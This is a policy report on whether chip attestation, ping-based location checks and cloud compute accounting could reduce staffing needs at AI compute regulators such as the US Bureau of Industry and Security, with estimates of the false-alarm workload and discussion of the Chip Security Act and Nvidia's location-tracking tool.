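# Can Chip Hardware and AI Review Replace Staff at an AI Regulator?

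## The work a regulator's staff do and the tools offered in their place

Most attempts to regulate the development of advanced AI focus on the computing it uses. Developers train a large model by running thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The total work is called compute and is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the usual reasons for regulating compute instead of algorithms or data: a big training run draws enough electricity for outsiders to notice, a government can keep chips from a buyer, and operations can be counted.

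Governments can regulate compute through licensing or caps. Under licensing, a company needs a regulator's permission before it acts, for example before it ships chips abroad or starts a training run above a certain size. A compute cap is a legal limit on how much compute one run may use or one party may hold. The United States already licenses exports of advanced chips. Caps exist mostly as proposals, such as the "Global Compute Pause Button" that Ansari describes, under which chips would halt a job once it reached a set number of operations.

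Either rule needs a numerical threshold. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and the developer must then assess and reduce the risk and report serious incidents. A US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports from developers above a training threshold and from operators of clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second with fast links between machines. A cluster running at 10²⁰ operations per second would reach the EU threshold in 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. In practice, a cluster with that theoretical peak would take longer, because clusters run well below their peak speed.

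A fixed threshold also creates more work for the regulator every year. According to Ansari, the compute behind leading models has doubled roughly every six months, so a model at a quarter of the threshold will have a successor that reaches it a year later. More runs come under the rule and the regulator receives more paperwork, even though the law hasn't changed.

Ansari found that the EU, the US order and the UK's voluntary scheme all relied on companies to report their own compute. None had an independent technical way to check a declared total or detect an undeclared run.

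### Six tasks and the tools proposed for them

Enforcing a licence or a cap comes down to six tasks, and the tools on offer cover them unevenly.

| Task | What a person does | Tool proposed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Locating chips | Visits the buyer and looks for the goods | Attestation (signed statements from the chip), joined to checks that time a signal's round trip |
| Counting compute | Compares a developer's declared total with whatever records exist | Compute accounting from cloud providers' records, or counters on the chip |
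| Checking what the compute is for | Asks for logs, questions engineers | Workload classification |
| Reading filings | Reads licence applications, safety frameworks and risk reports | AI review |
| Judging risk | Decides whether a buyer, a model or a run is acceptable | None |
| Investigating and punishing | Follows leads, gathers evidence, brings cases | None |

Compute accounting is the most mature of these tools. Cloud companies already log chip-hours, chip types, network layout and power draw to bill customers and catch fraud, and Ansari rates the use of these records as deployable now. But a provider cannot see a customer's jobs at another provider, and no provider can see into a developer's own data centre. Counters on the chip would cover both cases, but Ansari classes them as still needing research.

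Workload classification uses power, network and chip-use data to infer whether a job is AI training. Ansari cites classifiers that identified training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, but those tests ran in cooperative conditions. Nobody has systematically tested classifiers against customers who disguise a job as something else, and accuracy already drops when a customer spreads training over several providers.

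AI review needs no special hardware. A language model compares a filing with the rule and flags anything missing or unusual, and a person does the rest of the review.

The last two rows of the table are empty for different reasons. Software can help with judging risk by preparing the file or pointing out a precedent. But whether a particular buyer in a particular country should have a particular chip is partly a question of foreign policy, and the US system deliberately divides that decision among several departments. *Export Controls* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, describes how Defense, Energy and State each make their own recommendation on a licence application, and how disagreements go up to a committee. Reading applications faster does not settle those disagreements.

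Investigation needs legal powers that no tool has. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers to China through front companies in Southeast Asia. A location check might have alerted officials sooner, but someone would still have had to find out who was behind the companies and present the evidence in court. A chip that won't run without a valid licence comes closer to enforcement because it stops the violation itself, but officials are still needed to fine or prosecute the smuggler.

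### How attestation works

Several of these tools depend on a chip proving its identity remotely. The method is older than AI regulation, and data centres already use it to assure customers that a rented machine is running the right software.

The maker first burns a secret key into the chip's silicon at the factory. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed how this works on Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. Each H100 has its own permanent key, which only a small security processor inside the chip can read. The maker issues certificates for the matching public keys. Only the holder of the secret key can produce a signature, which anyone with the matching public key can then check.

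Later, a verifier checks the chip by sending it a challenge containing a fresh random number. The chip computes digital fingerprints of its firmware and settings, puts them in a report with the random number, and signs the report with a key derived from the burned-in secret. *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026) explains that without the random number, an owner could tamper with the machine and then replay a report from before the tampering.

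The verifier now checks that the signature traces back through a chain of certificates to the maker's root certificate, and that none of the certificates has been revoked. It also compares the fingerprints with a list of approved values. Any difference means that the chip is running firmware that is not on the list.

An attestation report that passes shows that the chip is genuine and in a known state, but a compute regulator wants to know more than that. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that Nvidia's mechanism does not show where the machine physically is. A report on firmware also does not show how many operations the chip has performed or for whom. To learn these things, someone has to add another measurement, such as a timed signal or a counter, and have the chip sign that too.

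The stamp can also be forged if the secret leaks. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the equivalent system in AMD's server processors, describes how researchers used software alone to extract the root secret from one generation of those processors. The secret would have let them forge reports for any firmware version on the affected processors. AMD patched the flaw they had used.

Even without a leak, the regulator has to trust the manufacturer, which holds the top keys and signs the firmware. Gu and colleagues found most of Nvidia's system closed to outside inspection. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats this as a serious problem between rival states, where one side may have designed the chips and could abuse its authority to sign updates. A domestic regulator has a milder version of the problem, because it licenses the exports of the company vouching for the chips. According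 to the same paper, the verifying side must provide its own vetted personnel, physical protection for its equipment and a secure system for tracking findings, all of which require staff.

### One real regulator: the Bureau of Industry and Security

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses and polices exports of advanced chips, is the best available baseline for an AI regulator. It does not license training runs, and its work also covers radars, some satellite parts and some firearms. But it does four of the six tasks: it locates goods, reads applications, judges risk and investigates.

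GAO counted 403 funded positions at BIS in fiscal year 2013 and 585 in 2024. More than half of the growth went to a new office for technology supply chains. Export Administration, which handles licensing, went from 217 positions to 218. Over roughly the same period, the number of licence applications it processed in a year rose from 24,782 to 37,943, or from about 114 per position to about 174. BIS described its computer upgrades as incremental. Output per position can evidently rise by half without a major new tool, so when an agency credits a tool with a similar rise, the tool may not be the cause.

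BIS's enforcement unit has grown, and the bureau wants to more than double its staff. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 July that the unit had 299 positions and sought 669 (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). The number of officials stationed overseas would rise from 25 to 65, and the unit's budget would rise from $122 million to $301 million, an increase of about $480,000 for each added position. Kessler said that the staff had more cases and leads than they could handle and that the unit ought to be "orders of magnitude larger".

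Most of the new posts are for investigators. Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) lists 290 agents and 23 support specialists. *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, mentions another 57 posts for generating leads and prosecuting cases. Together these make up the 370-post increase Kessler asked for. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that the agents would bring in enough in fines to cover their cost.

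The staff work closest to what a chip could do is the end-use check, a visit to confirm that exported goods are at the location named in the licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* records 1,840 such checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, nearly all of them after shipment. Officers posted at embassies and consulates made about 88% of them. If those officers were the 25 overseas officials in Kessler's testimony, they averaged about 65 checks each that year, across all types of controlled goods.

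Licensing has meanwhile lost staff. In spring 2026, Bloomberg reporters reviewed online profiles and interviewed insiders for *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, which ran in Transport Topics. They found that nearly a fifth of the 218 Export Administration staff had left, and some of their sources said at least 15 licensing officers had gone. Across BIS, headcount had fallen by 101, or 19%, since 2024.

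Licensing has also slowed. The average application took 38 days in 2023 and 62 days in 2025, while the number processed fell by about a fifth, to some 30,500. Most of the increase in processing time came before the staff left, as BIS reported an average of 60 days in 2024. The departures are therefore a poor explanation for it, though Senator Elizabeth Warren, in a letter on the website of the Senate Banking Committee (2026), asked Commerce whether they were the reason.

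The official average may understate how long reviews take, because it covers only applications that BIS has finished reviewing. In early 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, surveyed 31 exporters for *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*. Of these, 56% reported average reviews of more than 180 days, against a legal limit of 90. The firms were mostly in semiconductors and CSIS reached them through their trade associations, so the figure probably overstates the typical wait.

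How much automation could speed up licensing depends on what causes the delays. Bloomberg's sources described a suspension of processing in early 2025 and said that Kessler insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every licence. A person familiar with BIS's operations denied that tighter control had caused a backlog, and pointed to a 43-day government shutdown and a drop in applications. Several firms in the CSIS survey thought that applications for China were stuck at the last stage until BIS's leaders settled their policy. To the extent that these accounts are right, an AI system that read every application in a minute would barely shorten the queue.

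Congress has not yet funded the expansion. The House bill would give BIS all of the $450 million it requested for fiscal 2027, which is $215 million more than in 2026, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies*. The committee approved it in May by 32 votes to 28. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft of 12 November, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), would provide $414 million. Neither is law, and agencies are running on a stopgap that expires on 11 December. Trapnell (2026) reported on 30 November, in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, that the most likely outcome was another stopgap, perhaps into February or March. A stopgap normally holds agencies at their existing funding, so BIS will have to wait for the new agents unless Congress writes in an exception.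 The delay seems to be about the budget as a whole, since both committees were willing to give BIS most or all of what it wanted.

### Replacement, wider coverage and new work

A tool can change this picture in three quite different ways.

A tool can replace staff, so that fewer people enforce the same rule equally well. For example, if a signed location report means an officer in Singapore no longer needs to visit a data centre, BIS can eliminate the post. A tool can also widen coverage if the officer instead spends the day inspecting a warehouse that nobody would otherwise have visited. BIS then enforces the rule at more sites with the same payroll and number of visits. Or a tool can create new work, because people have to clear its false alarms, keep its list of approved firmware up to date and hear companies that dispute its findings.

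Even an accurate tool can produce many false alarms. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 computing jobs are unlicensed training runs, and that a classifier is right 95% of the time, both on jobs that break a rule and on jobs that do not. It catches 95 of the 100 unlicensed runs, but it also flags 5% of the other 9,900 jobs, which is 495. Staff then have 590 flags to work through, and about five in six are false. This saves a great deal of work if staff used to inspect all 10,000 jobs. If they used to inspect none, the regulator now catches violations it would have missed and needs people to handle 590 new cases.

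Much of the argument over chip tracking confuses replacing staff with extending what they can cover. Supporters of the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks on exported AI chips, present the signals as leads that would help BIS spot diversion. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* argues that hardware mandates "cannot replace intelligence-driven enforcement" because large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, so a chip that sends no signal may be switched off, and a chip in an approved country may still be used by a barred customer. These are good objections to replacing staff, but they are much weaker against the claim about coverage, since an investigator can use a lead that is sometimes wrong.

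BIS's request suggests that these tools could replace few of the staff it plans to add. Of the 370 enforcement posts, 290 are for agents, whose main work is the task for which no tool has been offered. A location check is most likely to replace the 40 extra posts overseas, about a ninth of the total, but even those officers inspect many goods that contain no AI chip.

If a tool halved the hours spent on an end-use check, nobody could work out from BIS's published figures how many posts that would free. BIS counts licences and checks, but GAO found that its figures leave out how long each one takes and how many people it needs. BIS did measure the time in a 2016 assessment, but its budget requests stopped mentioning it after fiscal 2017. GAO recommended a new long-term workforce plan in June 2025. Commerce agreed, then told GAO in December 2025 that it did not intend to respond further.

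## Checking where chips are by timing their signals

Ping-based location verification is the tool most likely to take over part of an end-use check. A trusted server sends a signal to an AI chip, times the reply and calculates how far away the chip could be at most. If that distance rules out every country except the one on the export licence, nobody has to travel to that country to confirm that the chip is there.

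Officials want such a tool because of smuggling. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. The estimate is uncertain because it has to include smuggling that nobody has noticed. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten schemes, which together set a minimum. Researchers at Epoch AI and CNAS have built statistical models to estimate the total. The true total is twice the known one if half of all smuggling escapes notice, and ten times the known one if 90% does.

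AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 chips worth $300 million went to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, traced restricted Nvidia chips to China through university purchases and through transshipment in Southeast Asia. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user, and each sale is a chance to divert it. Factories outside the US make most of these chips, so American officers have few opportunities to intercept them.

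### From a round trip to a distance

Light covers about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km per millisecond in the glass fibre that carries most long-distance internet traffic. If a chip's reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sent its signal, the round trip covered at most 2,000 km of fibre, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to that limit.

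A full check has five steps:

1. A "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns the signature.
3. The server stops the clock when the reply arrives, and checks the signature against the maker's certificate.
4. Software halves the round-trip time and multiplies it by 200 km per millisecond. The result is the radius of a circle around the server, and the chip must be inside it.
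5. Other landmark servers repeat the test. The chip must be where all the circles overlap.

For example, a chip in a Singapore data centre might respond to a server in the same city in 2 milliseconds, which puts it within 200 km of the server. If the chip were moved to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, it would take at least 26 milliseconds to respond to the same server over fibre.

The method is hard to cheat because no signal can travel faster than light. A smuggler can delay a chip's reply to make the chip look further from the server than it is, but can't make it look closer. A fast reply therefore proves that the chip is near the server, but a slow one proves very little, since the chip could be in Shenzhen, or it could be in Singapore behind a bad connection.

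The 200 km figure applies only to fibre. A smuggler with a chain of microwave towers could send signals through the air at nearly the speed of light. To set a limit that holds however the signal travels, a regulator would have to assume 300 km per millisecond, and a 10-millisecond reply would then only place the chip within 1,500 km.

The chip has to sign its reply because a smuggler could otherwise leave a cheap computer in Singapore to reply in place of a chip in Shenzhen. That computer does not have the chip's key, and the number is new each time, so the computer has to forward the number to Shenzhen and wait for the signature. This adds the 26 milliseconds that reveal the chip is not in Singapore.

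A leaked key would let the computer in Singapore sign for itself. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warn that anyone with physical access to a chip, including a smuggler, may be able to extract its key. They suggest recognising each chip by measurable quirks of its hardware instead. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

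This method needs little equipment. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the 2024 proposal in which the Washington think tank IAPS set out the idea, put the set-up cost at under $1 million. A worldwide network would need between 39 and 500 landmark servers, according to an analysis cited in R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026).

The chip's side of the exchange can run in software, firmware or hardware. Software is the cheapest and least secure option. Dedicated hardware is the most secure, but it can't be added to chips that have already been sold. Firmware, the low-level code that controls the chip, is a compromise because a company can update it on chips already in use. Some chips under export controls lack a trusted execution environment, the protected part of a processor that would hold the key and sign the replies, so an update alone would not enable them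 to take part.

### What the timing misses

Signal timing gives only a rough limit on how far away a chip is, which matters most near borders. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China and about 320 km from the Chinese city of Nanning. If a chip in Hanoi takes 4 milliseconds to answer a server across town, because of slow routing or the time it needs to sign its reply, the check can only place it within 400 km of the server, which doesn't rule out Nanning. Adding landmark servers helps only if the chip's replies reach them quickly. R Street points out that smugglers could deliberately put chips in such ambiguous areas.

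A chip may be serving the wrong customer even if it is in the right country. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* treats who has a chip and what they use it for as separate checks, and a ping doesn't establish either. An official who visits the building can at least ask who the customers are, but may see little evidence of those who rent the chips from abroad.

Nvidia now uses a tool of this kind on more than 100,000 chips. This weakens the argument that *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* made in Tech Policy Press in May 2025, that tracking was not feasible at scale.

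A bigger gap is that a chip can answer only when it is switched on and connected. IAPS notes that delay checks reveal little about chips in transit or in warehouses, which is when a distributor or reseller can divert them. A smuggler who gets a chip to China has no reason to let it contact a landmark server. The evidence of smuggling will then usually be that the chip doesn't respond, which also has many innocent causes.

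To notice that a chip has failed to check in, a regulator needs a list of the chips that should, with each one's buyer, approved site and first check-in date. Someone has to keep the list current as companies resell servers and move them between buildings. The system also cannot detect chips that their makers never enrolled. CSIS describes allegations that Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through front companies. Chips that Huawei designed would not have Nvidia's firmware.

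### The CSET comparison of pings and inspections

In October 2026, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, published a comparison of ways to check where exported chips are. They considered five categories: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. The last includes GPS, pings and "topology-based" methods, which infer a chip's location from the networks it connects to.

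A method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable to qualify. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. All the others fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy. A GPS receiver, for example, only listens for satellites, so an owner can make it report a false position by transmitting imitation signals beside it.

The researchers then compared the two qualifying methods on cost. They simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would find in each. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario.

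Such a lopsided result is believable because most of the cost of a ping system is fixed. Once the servers and firmware exist, another ping costs almost nothing, while another inspection requires a plane ticket and several days of an officer's time. But all 10 million scenarios are runs of one model with different inputs, so they aren't independent evidence, and anything the model leaves out is missing from every run.

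The number of diverted chips found per dollar also doesn't measure how many staff posts a ping system would save. The money for such a system goes largely to servers and to engineers at chip companies, so pings could be much more cost-effective than inspections without removing a single post at BIS. An inspector who finds an empty rack can also photograph it, copy the delivery records and question the manager, whereas a failed ping is only a reason to send an inspector.

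CSET concludes that the most effective system would probably combine pings with a small number of physical inspections, which Feldgoise told Tavenner would be especially useful for following up. CSET recommends that BIS initially let companies use any method that meets the four criteria. Feldgoise also said that pings have "serious limitations", and that they would make smuggling more expensive, but nobody can know how much smuggling that would deter.

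### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia introduced its Fleet Intelligence tool in 2025, and by 30 November 2026 it covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips. On that day, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the US to use the tool. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the tool combines signal delays with telemetry, the readings that servers send about their own operation, to judge whether chips are at their authorised locations. The tool is free, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026), and the wider compliance push particularly affects Nvidia's partners in Malaysia and Singapore.

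Nvidia describes a tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips "for BIS audits". It doesn't mention a continuous feed to BIS in its announcement, so officials would apparently see the results only when they audit a customer. BIS would still need auditors, though checking signed location records should take them less time than travelling to a site to count servers.

One hundred thousand chips is less than a quarter of the number that smugglers are thought to have moved into China in two years. Customers who adopted the tool voluntarily were also unlikely to be smugglers. The new requirement should reach some less willing customers, but it does not cover universities, or resellers who divert chips before a neocloud receives them. C4ADS found chips moving by both routes.

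Even with the tool, Nvidia will keep sending staff to customers' sites to verify that shipped products are still there. It has also created the post of chief compliance officer and a national security team under a new vice president.

The announcement came days before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, appeared in Congress, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*. In May 2025 Huang had said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips, but on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that smuggling was happening and that the supply chain had "sources of leakages". *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (Caro, 2026) argues that Nvidia grew by selling to everyone without needing to know where its chips ended up. If that is right, there is some reason to be cautious about a system in which the seller chooses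 which customers to check. Nvidia can also narrow or drop the requirement, since it is company policy and not law.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. The revised version, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported covered chips, for reliably verifying whether someone has illegally diverted them.

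The mechanism could be periodic on-site audits instead of a ping, and Commerce would decide which methods to accept. If it chose audits, the law would create a lot of inspection work, though private auditors might do most of it. Rehman, who has no legal background, sensibly objects to the word "periodic" because an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move incriminating hardware first.

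The reporting duty matters more for BIS's workload. Companies would have to tell the bureau whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has *not* gone to a forbidden destination, whether because the reply is slow or because there is none. They would first get a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism, so they would have to fix routine faults, such as an unplugged server, themselves instead of reporting each one. How much work reaches BIS therefore depends on how much time Commerce decides is reasonable.

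The March version would also let Commerce keep a record of every exported chip's location and user, but would not require it to. Rehman thinks the record should be compulsory. Without it, BIS probably couldn't make much use of the reports, because a location is suspicious only if it differs from the one on the licence.

Congress is considering these measures as part of the annual defence bill, which nearly always passes. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of chip bills on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). On 8 December, Shepardson and Freifeld reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026) that the newly released text included new requirements for businesses to track their chips. The House could vote within days, though the bill's wording may differ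 from the March version. If the final bill keeps the one-year deadline and the president signs it this month, the checks would become compulsory by December 2027.

The same defence bill would require a licence for remote access to AI chips. The Commerce Department has already tightened the rules on its own authority. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes a November rule that restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries. Each new licence adds sites whose chips someone may have to locate.

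Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reported that chip companies have resisted the Chip Security Act. Rehman suspects that lobbying, mainly by the Semiconductor Industry Association, is why the main deadline went from 180 days in the original bill to a year. Nvidia's best-known objection is that security mechanisms could become backdoors. In reply, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause under which the law may not be read as requiring a kill switch or geofencing. A chip that fails its location check can therefore keep working, so enforcement still depends on people to stop its owner.

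R Street, a think tank that generally favours free markets, makes a more technical case against the bill. It argues that giving the trusted execution environment a new network connection would open a route for attackers into the part of the chip meant to be safest. Attackers could also flood the landmark servers with traffic or tamper with network delays. The danger to the chip depends on the design, because code that only signs a random number exposes much less than code that accepts commands. The danger to the servers matters directly for staffing, because anyone who knocked out several of them could make thousands of honestly located chips fail their checks at once, and could time the attack to hide a real diversion among the failures.

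Careful tracking has always been expensive, so cost is a weaker objection than it may seem. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes how companies used to have employees watch a production run, follow the chips to their destination and account for every sealed crate.

### How many people would clear the flags

The number of staff a ping system needs depends mostly on its false-alarm rate. Suppose, for illustration, that the system checks a million chips once a week, that 0.1% of checks fail even though the chip is where it should be, that clearing each flag takes two hours, and that one employee works 1,600 hours a year. The system then makes 52 million checks a year and raises 52,000 false flags. Clearing them takes 104,000 hours, or 65 full-time staff. With a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, it takes 6.5.

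Grouping the flags by site reduces the staff's workload. Staff could open at most one case per site per week, however many chips fail there, because the operator can often explain all the failures in one phone call. If the million chips are in 500 data centres of 2,000 chips each, this limits the total to 26,000 cases a year.

| Assumption | Cases a year | Staff needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% false alarms, one case per chip | 52,000 | 65 |
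| 0.01% false alarms, one case per chip | 5,200 | 6.5 |
| 0.1% false alarms, one case per site per week | about 22,500 | about 28 |
| 2% of chips silent each week, one case per chip | 1,040,000 | 1,300 |
| 2% of chips silent each week, one case per site per week | 26,000 | about 33 |

The 22,500 figure is based on false alarms occurring at random across chips. Each site would then average two a week, and about 86% of sites would have at least one in any given week. In practice, many alarms would share a cause, such as a failed network switch, so they would affect fewer sites and create even fewer cases. But a site with hundreds of silent chips may take much longer than two hours to clear.

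The two rows on silent chips are the most worrying. A timing error often disappears on a second attempt. If 0.1% of checks fail at random and the software repeats each failed check once, only about 52 false flags a year remain. Repeating the check does not help if the server stays off. A 2% rate of silence is a guess, but a modest one, because the industry rarely runs all its chips at once. A regulator that treated every silent chip as a separate case would need more than four times the staff of BIS's enforcement unit.

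The regulator could instead ignore small numbers of failures. If staff opened a case only when at least 20 of a site's 2,000 chips failed in the same week, random timing errors would almost never trigger one. But a manager could then secretly sell a dozen chips without triggering a case. Staff could catch some of these thefts by looking for chips that fail week after week, but this would again flag chips that are merely broken or in storage.

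Pings could also save staff time by making some inspections unnecessary. BIS's overseas officers appear to average about 65 end-use checks a year each. At that rate, visiting all 500 sites once a year would take about eight officers. Visiting them every week, as often as the pings, would take 400, but no agency would hire that many for this, so they shouldn't be counted as a saving. Pings could therefore replace the work of at most eight officers, while clearing the flags at a 0.1% false-alarm rate would take about 28, even under site grouping. On these assumptions, BIS would have far better coverage but need more staff, unless the companies cleared most of the flags before reporting them.

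Location data could still help regulators direct their limited resources, as AI Frontiers and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund both argue. An inspector with time for 65 visits a year does better with a ranked list of suspicious sites than with a random list, even if half the ranked sites have done nothing wrong. This is a reasonable answer to the worry that false positives would overwhelm investigators, but only if BIS is free to ignore weak flags and has no legal duty to resolve every one.

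Investigating a real diversion would take far longer than two hours. If 8,000 chips stopped responding because a front company had shipped them to Russia, agents would have to trace the buyers, the freight and the payments, perhaps for months. BIS's enforcement staff already have more leads than they can follow, so the value of another depends on whether it is better than those already waiting. Pings have an advantage over a competitor's tip, which may offer only a name, because they can show which site lost its chips and in which week.

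## Counting compute from cloud providers' records

A timed signal can show that a chip is still in Singapore, but not how much work it has done or for whom. If a cloud company owns the chip, it already has a rough idea of both, because it bills customers for their use. A regulator with access to the billing records could estimate a customer's compute without visiting a data centre or adding anything to the chip.

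According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), some providers bill by the second, and some also record how busy each chip is. Providers normally can't inspect a customer's code or data. Customers would find it hard to falsify the billing records, because these describe the provider's own machines, but they can often give a false name or address.

### From chip-hours to FLOP

The basic estimate is a multiplication:

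compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that chips reach. It is well below 100% in training, partly because chips wait for data from one another.

Suppose a customer rents 20,000 Nvidia H100s for 60 days, or 5.18 million seconds. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so at peak speed the chips would perform 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations. At 34% utilisation, the figure *Governing Through the Cloud* uses in an example, they would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵. That is over the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but under the threshold of 10²⁶ in the 2023 US executive order.

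The bill doesn't show utilisation, so an official has to estimate how far off the assumed figure could be. These chips would have to run at 96% of peak to reach 10²⁶ operations, which is unrealistic for a large training run. But an H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so a run using them would need only 48% of the 8-bit peak. The provider would need measurements from the machines, such as chip activity or memory traffic, to determine whether the run reached 10²⁶. Power draw is a rougher guide because it doesn't rise in proportion to the work done.

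Published estimates can be imprecise too. *Governing Through the Cloud* estimates that a customer would need 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% utilisation to reach 10²⁶ operations, but that much computing comes to about 1.6 × 10²⁶. An error of that size doesn't matter for most customers, who are far below the threshold, but it could determine whether a customer close to the threshold is judged to have crossed it.

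Even an exact total is only an upper limit on the size of any single training run. The customer with 20,000 chips could have trained one large model or a dozen small ones, or used the chips to answer questions from the public. A low enough total therefore rules out a large run at that provider, but no total can prove that one took place. Few customers of any provider rent enough chips to train a leading model, so software could rule out nearly all of them and leave a short list for staff to check.

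Because regulators have mostly taken developers' totals on trust, this would add a cheap check but eliminate few existing posts.

### The American and European thresholds

Of the two reporting duties in the 2023 US order, the one for clusters was easier to check than the one for training runs. The threshold for training runs was 10²⁶ operations, so developers had to estimate or measure utilisation. The duty for clusters applied to those with network links faster than 100 gigabits per second and a computing capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second, which takes about 100,000 H100s. An owner only had to count the chips and look up their specifications.

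The order also had separate reporting rules for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. Billing records would be little help with these, because a provider doesn't see what data a customer uses.

In early 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. *Governing Through the Cloud* suggested that, before supplying enough chips for a reportable run, providers also ask for proof that the customer had notified the government, which would give providers part of the regulator's work. The order lasted only until January 2025. Ansari notes that nobody had tested how accurate or complete the reports would be if companies tried to evade the rules.

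The EU's threshold is lower, at 10²⁵ operations, which 10,000 H100s would reach in about 34 days at 34% utilisation. The developer calculates its own total. If it rented its chips, EU officials could ask the cloud provider for the chip-hours and repeat the calculation. This would probably take a few hours for each model, and would expose a developer that had understated its total by half.

Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU AI Act's threshold to 10²⁶ and review it periodically. The Act allows changes to the threshold but has no formula for automatic updates. If the compute used to train leading models keeps doubling every six months, a tenfold increase in the threshold would offset only about 20 months of growth.

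### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Until last month, a Chinese company that couldn't buy advanced American chips could often rent them in another country. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this to a 2009 BIS opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, that selling cloud computing was not an export.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrowed the gap on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The data centre's operator needs a licence if it takes on such customers after the chips arrive.

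"Significant" refers to how much computing capacity a customer can use, not how many operations the customer runs. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100's TPP is about 1,000 × 16, or 16,000, so the threshold is around 750 H100s. At 34% utilisation, those chips would take about 15 months to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

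A capacity limit is easier to administer than a limit on operations because nobody has to estimate utilisation. It also applies before any training starts. The rule counts linked data centres together, so an operator can't stay under the limit by dividing a customer's chips between two connected sites.

Identifying the customer takes more work, because data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must investigate whether anyone in the listed countries directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. The rule also amends the recordkeeping part of the export regulations, under which companies generally keep records for five years and must produce them if BIS asks. Companies therefore do the initial research, but BIS still has to decide on the applications.

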